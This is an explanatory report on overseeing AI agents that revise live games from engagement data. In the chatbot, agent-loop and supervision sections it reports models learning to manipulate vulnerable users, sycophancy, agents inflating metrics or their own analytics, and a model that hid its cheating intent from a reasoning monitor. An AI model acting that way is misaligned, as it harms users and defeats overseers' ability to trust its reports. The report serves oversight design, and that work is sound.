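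These results are reassuring about play in general, but they don't support engagement as a measure of quality. If extra hours have almost no average effect on well-being, a developer cannot treat them as evidence of harm or of benefit. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest results on this. It covers 703 adults in the United States who had together played 150 Nintendo Switch games for over 140,000 hours, or about 200 hours per person. Playing time did not predict well-being over any period from an hour to a year. "Gaming life fit", the players' own assessment of how valuable their gaming time was, did predict it.

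Ballou and colleagues could not rule out an effect of playing time on well-being, because their tests for the absence of one were inconclusive, but they consider meaningful effects that last more than two hours after play unlikely. The link between well-being and perceived value could also run the other way, since people who feel well may judge all their activities more kindly. And a good game, like a good film, need not raise anybody's life satisfaction. Still, the finding suggests that a short question about whether the time was well spent provides information that a count of hours does not.

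Some games deliberately make players put in long hours. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players* builds on interviews with people who played games "designed to drive spending", which may make a player either repeat a tedious task many times or pay to skip it. The players described problems with money, emotions, study or work, sleep and relationships, and some of these problems came from the time they had put in. In such a game's telemetry, a player who repeats a task for 40 hours to avoid paying looks like one who plays for 40 hours out of enjoyment.

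### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Some chatbot developers have already optimized for engagement, as a game developer would by making it a coding agent's target. Chai runs a platform for social chatbots, which people talk to for entertainment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used its conversation records to label replies automatically as engaging or not, then trained a reward model on those labels. When a user writes a message, the chatbot drafts several replies and the system rejects those the reward model scores poorly.

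This is selection on a proxy, like the choice among 100 versions of a game, but it happens at every turn of a conversation. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The gain in retention is impressive because people had to decide to come back. But both outcomes measure engagement, which the method was built to increase, and the results would look the same whether users enjoyed the company more or just found it harder to leave.

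*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. In runs where only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

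That pattern is hard to detect with the usual tests. If a reviewer reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves one of the vulnerable 2% of users ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). Averaging over all users dilutes the harm to the targeted group by a factor of fifty. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens with real people. A game that adapts to each player could behave similarly, for example by showing its most insistent offers only to the few people who find them hard to refuse.

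The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

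The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish an experiment isolating each change, so the exact contribution of the ratings is unknown.

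Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had its own experts talk to the model, and gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, while some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' impressions because the numbers were favourable, and later called this "the wrong call".

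A larger A/B test would not have changed that decision. The test correctly measured how users reacted, and adding users would only have made that measurement more precise. It was also a poor check on the training, because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among their measures, so a model trained to earn more approval could be expected to do well on them. The timing of the feedback made the problem worse, because people rate an answer when they read it but may find out only weeks later that it encouraged a bad decision. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

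OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, but the problem persists in the industry. In May 2026 Willison quoted an Anthropic study of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour stood out in conversations about spirituality, where it appeared in 38%, and relationships, where it appeared in 25%. Engagement was not necessarily the cause, since a model can also learn to flatter from paid raters who prefer agreement. The figures do suggest that flattery is most common where users cannot easily check the answer.

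Games can also flatter players, for example by secretly weakening opponents after the player loses or by celebrating a trivial success with fireworks. Players often enjoy this, and a designer can use it well. But learning from likes gives a coding agent no incentive to stop where a good designer would.

### Purchases that players did not intend

Purchase records can also mislead, although money may seem a more reliable signal than time because people are careful with it. One example is the action that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Epic Games, the maker of the online game Fortnite.

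In December 2022 the FTC announced two settlements with Epic worth $520 million in total. Epic had to pay a $275 million penalty for breaking children's privacy rules, the largest the agency had ever obtained for violating one of its rules. It also had to pay $245 million to refund players for its billing practices and its use of dark patterns, interface designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

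According to the FTC, Fortnite's confusing and inconsistent button layout meant that players could incur a charge by pressing a single button, and children could buy things without a parent's consent. The FTC also alleged that Epic put the refund button in a hard-to-find place under the settings and locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic settled these allegations. The final order prohibits the company from using dark patterns to charge players, and the FTC has since announced a round of refunds worth more than $72 million.

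In a sales log, an accidental purchase looks the same as a deliberate one. If an A/B test compared two button layouts by revenue, the layout that caused more accidental purchases would win. If the refund option is hard to find, few of these purchases will be recorded as mistakes. An agent that tried layouts at random and kept the most profitable could therefore arrive at a dark pattern even if nothing in its code or instructions refers to deceit.

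### Europe's proposed rules on addictive design

The European Commission wants to regulate designs that take people's time as well as those that take their money. It proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before the act becomes law, and either may change it.

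The draft Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 countries. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft expressly treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating people into staying, even if they never buy anything. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the draft and a separate proposal on children's online safety, the KIDS Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding provisions of an EU legislative text.

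Several of its provisions would affect games.

| Subject | Players under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes and other paid random rewards | Banned | Allowed, with published odds and a way to switch them off |
| Paying to win or to progress | Banned | Allowed |
| Paid virtual currency | Off unless a parent approves | Prices shown in real money |

Article 17 would require companies to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI as examples. A streak rewards a player for returning every day and removes the reward after a missed day, so it raises retention almost by definition.

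*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the rule applies both to features a company designed to encourage compulsive use and to features it could reasonably have foreseen would do so. The second test could matter a great deal for AI-made games. If a developer told a coding agent to maximise playing time and let it publish whatever worked, a regulator could argue that a compulsive feature was foreseeable, even if nobody asked for one. No court has considered this argument, and the rule's wording may change before one can.

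EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. In the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, a period the post describes as short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

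Two European games trade bodies called the limits on loot boxes, virtual currency, paying to win and retention features "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). One of their complaints is that the draft allows a game's age rating to count as evidence of whom it targets, which they believe would treat every game rated below 18 as a game for children. Since June 2026 the European rating system, PEGI, has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16. Petrov points out that, on the industry's reading, a rating of 16 would make those items illegal in a game, so a publisher that wanted to keep selling them would need a rating of 18.

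A more basic objection is that the law provides no sound way to distinguish addictive features from enjoyable ones. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. ITIF argues that an engrossing book might fail a test based on "excessive" use. The studies of playing time support part of this criticism, because they found no general harm from long hours. But a feature can make people play more than they want to without causing a disorder. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a player who stays for nine unwanted rounds is worse off but has no illness. The objection is more convincing as a point about measurement, because a regulator who looked only at session lengths could not tell that player from one who loved every round.

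Others think the draft requires too little of companies. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises it for leaving addictive features on until users switch them off. The Commission had considered turning them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. The figure leaves out respondents who didn't want action, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

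The default would also determine what developers learn from players. A player who turns off a streak and keeps playing has shown that they like the game and dislike the pressure to return. Ordinary engagement data cannot separate enjoyment from the effect of that pressure. But many people never open a settings menu, so if streaks are on by default and only 3% of players turn them off, the other 97% may be content, indifferent or unaware that they have a choice. If streaks are off by default, the players who turn them on have at least made a decision, and a developer could count them.

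## Supervising an AI system that builds and revises games

The Digital Fairness Act is still a draft. Until such rules apply, the platform and the game's owner decide what a coding agent may do to a game that people are already playing. Playgama has had to decide this in some detail, because the tools it launched in October 2026 let an agent publish a game, read its players' data, revise the game and publish it again.

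### One turn of Playgama's loop

The developer first connects the agent to a Playgama account, on a page that lists what the agent will be able to do. The agent then uploads the game and waits for an automatic check of the build. Playgama's *MCP Server*, the guide to these tools, explains that the game goes live at a temporary link, where anyone can play it before a moderator sees it. The agent can also offer a "boost", an advertising campaign that brings in players, but Playgama instructs agents to ask before starting one because it can't be undone. Once enough people have played, the agent reads the telemetry and error reports, suggests changes and uploads a new build.

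Playgama deliberately left submission to moderation out of the agent's tools, so a person has to submit the game. But once a game is in the main catalogue, updates reach players without moderation as soon as the developer approves them, so a moderator may approve the first version and never see later ones.

This approval is the developer's main chance to intervene, but a developer who has approved an update every morning for a month may no longer closely read the agent's short note on what players will notice. In the interview with 80 Level, Kachmar says that some developers will choose among the agent's suggestions, while others can let it apply them on its own. Kachmar also foresees "improvement loops that refine the game with no developer involved".

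Pitch Labs is already trying to build such a loop for Matchday, a football game in limited release, according to GameAnalytics, which sells the studio analytics software. A data science agent queries player records, a product manager agent turns the findings into specifications, and an engineering agent builds and ships them. Each daily cycle has a goal, such as raising the share of new players who come back the next day. People calibrate the system at the start, and the studio wants to remove them almost entirely from later decisions. GameAnalytics wrote this account to promote its product and gives no results, so it is evidence of what studios are attempting but only weak evidence of how well it works.

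### What the loop rewards

Playgama's loop does not retrain the model, but it still favours some changes over others, because the agent receives data on retention, playing time and where people quit, and the developer asks it to use that data to improve the game. Playgama's recommendations and advertising favour the same kinds of changes, although, according to Playgama's product page, the advertising may start only after a threshold number of sessions.

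To qualify in Playgama's *Weekly Challenge*, the contest for open-world games, a game needs more than 100 sessions and an average playing time of at least five minutes. The qualifying game with the most likes wins. A game can qualify even if 95% of its sessions are short, for example if 190 sessions last two minutes each and ten last 62 minutes. Counting total likes also favours whichever game gets the most visitors, and Playgama sends extra traffic to games whose makers post videos of them.

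An agent can raise the average playing time without getting anyone to play longer. Suppose 500 casual players stay for five minutes each and 500 keen ones for 25, an average of 15 minutes. If an update drives away half the casual players, the average rises to 18.3. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar effect in chatbots, where a model can score better by leading users towards requests it handles well, without improving on any single request. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which users may have learned not to ask for things an old model did badly, so a test can miss a new model's improvement. Similarly, an agent might repair a game's broken multiplayer mode, see no increase in its use because everyone had given up on it, and delete the mode.

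A supervisor has other signals to choose from, and each has its own weakness.

| Signal | Delay | Main cost | What it can grade | How an agent could score well without a better game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks and computed measures | Seconds to minutes | Very little computing | Whether the game runs, whether players can finish levels, how much levels vary | Create differences that players don't notice |
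| Simulated players | Minutes to days | Computing, sometimes with training for each game | Exploits, dominant strategies, relative difficulty | Fit the game to the program's weaknesses |
| Model judge | Minutes | A dollar or two per session | Visible features and obvious faults | Add features that the judge likes to count |
| Small playtest | Days | Testers' and researchers' time | Confusion and first impressions | Polish the first half-hour |
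| Telemetry and likes | Days | Players' time when a version is bad | Where people quit, common crashes | Drive away casual players, or ask for a like just after a win |
| A/B test | Weeks | Thousands of players, some with a worse version | A change's effect on recorded behaviour | Add pressure to keep playing |
| Questions and return rates after several months | Months | Waiting, and few replies | Whether the game was worth people's time | Lose unhappy players before the question reaches them |

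The signals that arrive quickly enough for nightly revisions are mostly the ones an agent can most easily improve without making the game better. *GrowthHacker* (2025) notes that live experiments take several weeks and may harm users, and it instead tests agents on estimating a new policy's results from old logs. This method works only where the old version sometimes made the same choices as the new one, so it cannot assess a mechanic that nobody has played. It is sensible to let the agent work from the quick signals and to reserve some slow ones for judging the agent.

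Few platforms could rely on people to inspect every game. Astrocade, which hosts AI-made games, has 10 million monthly users, according to Zwiezen (2026). Astrocade (2026) says its users publish thousands of games a day. If that meant 3,000, spending ten minutes on each of a day's games would take 500 hours. The platform ranks games by players' reactions, including median playing time.

### Generators that learn from reactions

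Training a generator on players' reactions would apply the same pressure more strongly, because it would change how the generator builds every later game. Research on games in 2026 mostly uses stand-ins for players. In *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026), a model plays a game for ten one-minute rounds, keeping its memory between them, and writes a report after each. A second agent then revises the game, aiming for beginners to reach 10–30% of an expert's result and intermediate players 50–70%. Across ten browser games, the revisions increased the model's average improvement with practice by 2.7 to 21.9 percentage points, depending on its intelligence setting. Cheng assumes that people learn as the model does. A generator could also raise the measured improvement by making the first round confusing, although PlayCraft's instructions include making games visually clear.

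*PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) refines games for five simulated personas and reports preference ratings 9.2% higher than the best alternative. *Beyond Asking* (2026) used twelve real people. Each played one level built from their questionnaire answers and another built from their recorded behaviour, and a language model estimated their ability from their play. On the behaviour-based levels, its estimates were above the starting level for all twelve people. On the questionnaire-based levels, some were above and some below it. Higher apparent ability could mean that a level suited the player or that it was easy, and neither is the same as enjoyment. *Comparing Experiences of Speech-Driven Game Modification* (2026) observes that when agent loops let a person take part, the input comes from one person, in writing, after play.

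Some designs don't use live reactions. *CreativeGame* (2026) combines seven signals, including whether the game's mechanics have changed and whether it runs. It doesn't use a model judge's opinion as the main reward because judges tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever they see. A failed runtime test halves the reward, so a broken game with full marks for everything else could still score 0.40, ahead of a working game with few new ideas. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* proposes training on the game engine's checks and a developer's decision to accept or reject the result. The engine checks are hard to fool, but the generator would learn what persuades a developer, who misses the same problems as any other inspector.

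Companies have gone further with other products. Meta's *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that writes adverts, which the company trained against a reward model of advert performance and then A/B tested. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a method that learns from past randomised experiments but compares adverts only within the same experiment, because click rates also depend on the audience and the timing. For the same reason, a game developer should be reluctant to compare a version played on Monday with one played on Saturday. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models trained mainly on curated preference data. Predictions of user behaviour have a secondary role because the behavioural data stay noisy even after heavy filtering. This approach seems a better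 starting point for games than retention alone, though curated preferences can also contain mistakes.

### Releasing a version in stages

A staged release gives a new version to larger and larger groups of players, with a check before each increase. The chance that a stage reveals a fault depends on how often the fault appears.

| Fault appears in | Chance of seeing it in 100 sessions | In 10,000 sessions | In 1,000,000 sessions |
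|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 sessions | 99% | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 10% | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 1 in 20,000 sessions | 0.5% | 39% | Near certainty |

Suppose the fault erases a player's saved progress. If it occurs once in 1,000 sessions, releasing the version straight to a million sessions would erase progress about 1,000 times. Stopping after the 10,000-session stage would limit that to about ten. The rarer fault, at 1 in 20,000, has a 61% chance of not appearing in that stage, and would then erase progress about 50 times in the full release. An extra stage of 100,000 sessions would reveal it with 99% probability, with about five saves erased during the stage.

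These figures hold only if somebody notices the fault when it happens. The game has to log damaged saves, and the supervisor has to decide beforehand what will halt the release. A reasonable rule might halt it after a single erased save, or if crashes exceed 0.5% of sessions. Small changes in playing time should not trigger a halt, because they are usually noise. The agent should not be able to edit the rule or start the next stage.

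Stages of a fixed size also do little against exploits and stale metagames, which take time and contact between players to develop. If 1% of players get a new card and mostly meet players without it, they cannot develop the counter-strategies that a full release would produce. Releasing to a whole server or region is better. Roblox (2026) did something like this with Build, its tool for making games from text prompts, by opening publication first to users in New Zealand. For a competitive game, the developer should keep the stage open for weeks, which rules out rewriting the game every night.

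### Measures the agent does not see

Play2Code hides its scoring rubric from the agents that build and test a game. A live game needs similar secrecy. A month after players start, the supervisor could ask a random sample of them whether their time was well spent, and keep the answers off any dashboard the agent can read. The question should come from the platform rather than from the game, because an agent that can read the game's code would find it there.

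Hidden measures become less secret with use, because the agent or its developer learns something about the hidden answers each time the supervisor rejects a version over them. After a hundred rejections, the surviving version has in effect been selected for good answers, much as if the agent had seen them. The measures stay useful longer if the supervisor uses them to detect problems and not to choose the best version.

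The agent can also affect the measures it does see. On Playgama it adds the analytics events itself, so if a careless edit recorded "tutorial finished" one screen too early, the tutorial would appear to have improved. A supervisor should prevent the agent from editing the code for a few core events, or compare those events with server records.

### Limits on what the agent may change

Playgama's agents can edit the list of items that a game sells. A supervisor who worries about dark patterns should remove that ability, along with control over notifications, advertising frequency and rewards for daily visits. Changing these settings can quickly raise engagement or income without improving the game. The agents can still propose changes for a person to approve one at a time.

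Technical barriers are good at blocking invalid changes. Metaplay, which sells software for running online games, gives agents read-only access by default. Its servers reject illegal actions, and settings with the wrong type of value fail before the game runs. Metaplay also describes tests that catch further errors before a person reviews the change. But $49.99 and $4.99 are both valid prices, so these safeguards can't replace a rule about prices.

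Changes that differ between players need particular care. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches new analytics and experimentation tools* reports that Roblox creators can alter values in a live game without restarting it, and set different values for different groups, for example to make a dungeon easier for newcomers. The same function could also target offers at vulnerable players, and a supervisor who opened the game on an ordinary account would not see them. The supervisor should therefore review every variant and who receives it.

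### Control groups that stay on the old version

An agent's record of its own successes will usually overstate the real gains. Suppose the true effects of its changes on the return rate vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With about 8,500 players per version, each A/B test has an error with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The agent tests 100 changes and keeps the 50 or so that look better. Their measured gains add up to about 27 points, but if effects add together, the real gain is only about 5 points.

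To find this out, the developer can keep a random group of players on the original version and compare it with everyone else at the end. With 10,000 new players in each group, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, which is small enough to tell 5 points from 27. The control group misses six months of improvements, but the developer should still give it fixes for security problems and lost progress. In a multiplayer game, these players also need opponents on the same version, which may be practical only if the game is popular.

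### Rollback

A faulty update can leave problems that restoring the old code does not fix, as World of Warcraft's infected pets showed. These include damaged saves, duplicated gold and purchases of an item that no longer works. Before each release, the developer should therefore copy the players' data as well as the code, and rehearse restoring both. Restoring old data also deletes everything players have achieved since the copy was made, so the developer needs to act quickly when an update goes wrong.

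The agent may therefore make changes within the staged release that the developer can fully reverse, such as adjusting an enemy's speed. A person has to approve any action that can't be undone, such as a notification, a charge or one of Playgama's boosts.

### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

Waiting six months to judge each change is impractical, so developers would like to predict the six-month result from the first week. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a method for this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). The analyst uses past data to learn how a set of early outcomes $S$ predicts a long-term outcome $Y$:

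$$h(s) = E[Y \mid S = s].$$

In a new experiment, the analyst computes $h(S)$ for everyone and compares its average between the groups. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. The first year and a half of data would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

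The method assumes that the early outcomes capture the treatment's whole effect on the later outcome, so that people with the same early outcomes have the same later outcome on average, whichever version they received. It also assumes that the relationship between early and later outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

Suppose that 40% of past players who returned on day seven were still playing after six months, compared with 5% of those who did not return. In the current version, 20% return on day seven, so the index predicts that $0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 12\%$ will still be playing at six months. An agent then offers a large prize for logging in on day seven, which raises the return rate to 30% and the prediction to 15.5%. If the additional players return only for the prize, 5% of them will still be playing at six months, the same rate as for players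 who do not return. The true six-month figure then remains 12%.

Athey and colleagues built their index after the programme had ended, so nobody had been adjusting the programme to raise it. An agent told to raise the index will try many ways of increasing early returns, and most of the easy ones don't improve the long-term outcome. The index's past accuracy is then weak evidence that it will predict the effects of the agent's changes, because it was measured on changes that people had made for other reasons. A developer can test the index by choosing a few of the agent's changes at random, following their players for the full six months and comparing the results with the predictions. The long-term outcome also needs to be worth predicting, since an index trained to forecast six-month playing time would have all the faults of playing time.

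### Revising repeatedly on the same data

Searching a week of sessions for the point where the most players quit, as Playgama suggests, can mislead an agent. Suppose a game has 20 levels, each with a true quitting rate of 10%, and 400 players attempt each one in a week. By chance alone, the worst level will appear to lose about 12.8% of its players. If the agent redesigns that level, the measured rate will probably fall back to around 10% the next week, even if the redesign did nothing. The agent will then record a fall of more than a fifth, and it can record a similar false improvement every week on a different level.

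The problem gets worse when the agent looks for explanations in the same log. If it tests enough features of players or levels, some will look significant by chance. Such a pattern will always hold in the log where the agent found it, so confirmation has to come from new players or data the agent has not used.

Data held back for this purpose also lose their value if the agent consults them after every revision. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues propose putting an algorithm between the analyst and the held-back data. If the result from the analyst's own data roughly matches the result from the held-back data, the algorithm returns only the analyst's result. Otherwise, it returns the held-back result with some random noise added. This lets the analyst ask many more questions before starting to fit quirks of the held-back data. A platform could offer agents such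 an algorithm for its telemetry, although the number of safe questions is still limited, and old data cannot show how players will react to something new.

### Outcomes or process

The methods above supervise an agent mainly by its results. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, argued for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and supervising those steps directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, offer no outcomes to train on, and warned that powerful systems optimised for outcomes will learn to game whatever measures those outcomes.

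The first experiments used school mathematics. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that rewarding correct final answers produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) got a clearer result on harder problems, using reward models to choose among many attempted solutions. The model trained on labels for each step chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

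Process supervision suits mathematics because an expert can tell whether a step is valid, but a designer cannot reliably tell whether a change to a game is sound. Optional coins looked harmless to experienced designers, and Majors had a sensible reason for rewriting Nadu. An agent could explain each change well and still ruin the game, which is a strong objection to supervising process alone, at least for balance and enjoyment. The objection is much weaker for a hidden refund button, which a reviewer can recognise as wrong without player data.

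*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, combines the two approaches. An overseer rewards each action based on how good they expect its consequences to be, and the agent receives no reward for what happens later. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a multi-step trick that the overseer would not have approved. In a game studio, the designer would approve a proposal for its stated reason, then use the live results to judge the next one better. However, the agent would not learn to make good changes whose value the designer cannot foresee, and the coin and tutorial experiments suggest there are many of these.

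Reading an agent's reasoning helps catch bad motives, but rewarding the agent for acceptable reasoning can backfire. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down that it intended to. A supervisor should therefore read the changes to a game as well as the agent's notes about them, and avoid scoring the agent on how reassuring those notes are.

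Companies also use supervised agents to improve recommendation systems. *AgentX* (2026) points out that agent research usually assumes a fixed target and a reward that a program can verify, and a live recommender has neither. Its agents write code, test it online and learn from the results, while a monitoring system issues alerts and keeps an audit trail. In *A/B Agent* (2026), experts may block a strategy that threatens the system, but they do not edit strategies, and live A/B tests determine which ones are beneficial. This division is consistent with the finding that experts predict benefits badly. But if the tests measure engagement, nobody is responsible for checking whether users are better off. A game studio could keep the same division and also let its reviewers block changes that would harm players.

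Researchers on scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described the problem as training a system on an objective that takes too much time or money to evaluate often, which fits games well. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges could not read, though the debaters could quote from them. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate without help.

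The stories in that experiment already contained the answers, and a game also contains the answers to some questions about it. A model that argues a card is broken can prove it by playing the combination while a supervisor with no skill at the game watches. AI reviewers could search every update this way and list each changed price. How players will behave next month can't be read from the code, so two models debating it can offer only forecasts. Better forecasts would help a supervisor decide what to release first and where to look for trouble, but someone would still have to compare them with what players did. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* lists repeated software revision and representative automated testing among the less established parts of the field, so relying on such forecasts now would be premature.

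### What players are owed

Unlike playtesters, who know they are testing a game, people who open a link on a games site may not know that an agent will study their session and change the game overnight.

The best-known dispute about users' consent to experiments concerns Facebook. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported an experiment that changed how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw for a week. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's terms as consent. After public protests, the journal published a statement of concern about whether the users had given informed consent and had been able to opt out.

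Companies reply that they change their products all the time, and that an experiment at least measures the effect. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That reaction is hard to defend if nobody knows which policy is better. An agent that gives an untested update to all players exposes more people to it than an A/B test would, and learns less. The case for asking permission therefore depends mainly on how the versions might affect people, and much less on whether the versions are assigned at random.

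A visible notice that the game is experimental and records play, along with an easy way to report problems, is probably enough for ordinary changes such as a slower enemy. A version that could destroy months of progress needs players' explicit agreement. Deliberately testing how much pressure people will tolerate to spend money or keep playing is hard to justify even with consent, because such tests work best on the people least able to refuse. Children cannot give the same consent as adults. Roblox lets age-checked users aged nine and over try Build, but during its test period only those aged 16 and over can play the published games.

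The developer should also restore anything a faulty version took from players, including purchases and progress, without making them prove the fault. It can also let anyone switch to a stable version that the agent does not change. A sudden rise in the number of players using that version would be a warning worth investigating, but they could not replace a random control group because players who choose to switch would differ from those who don't.
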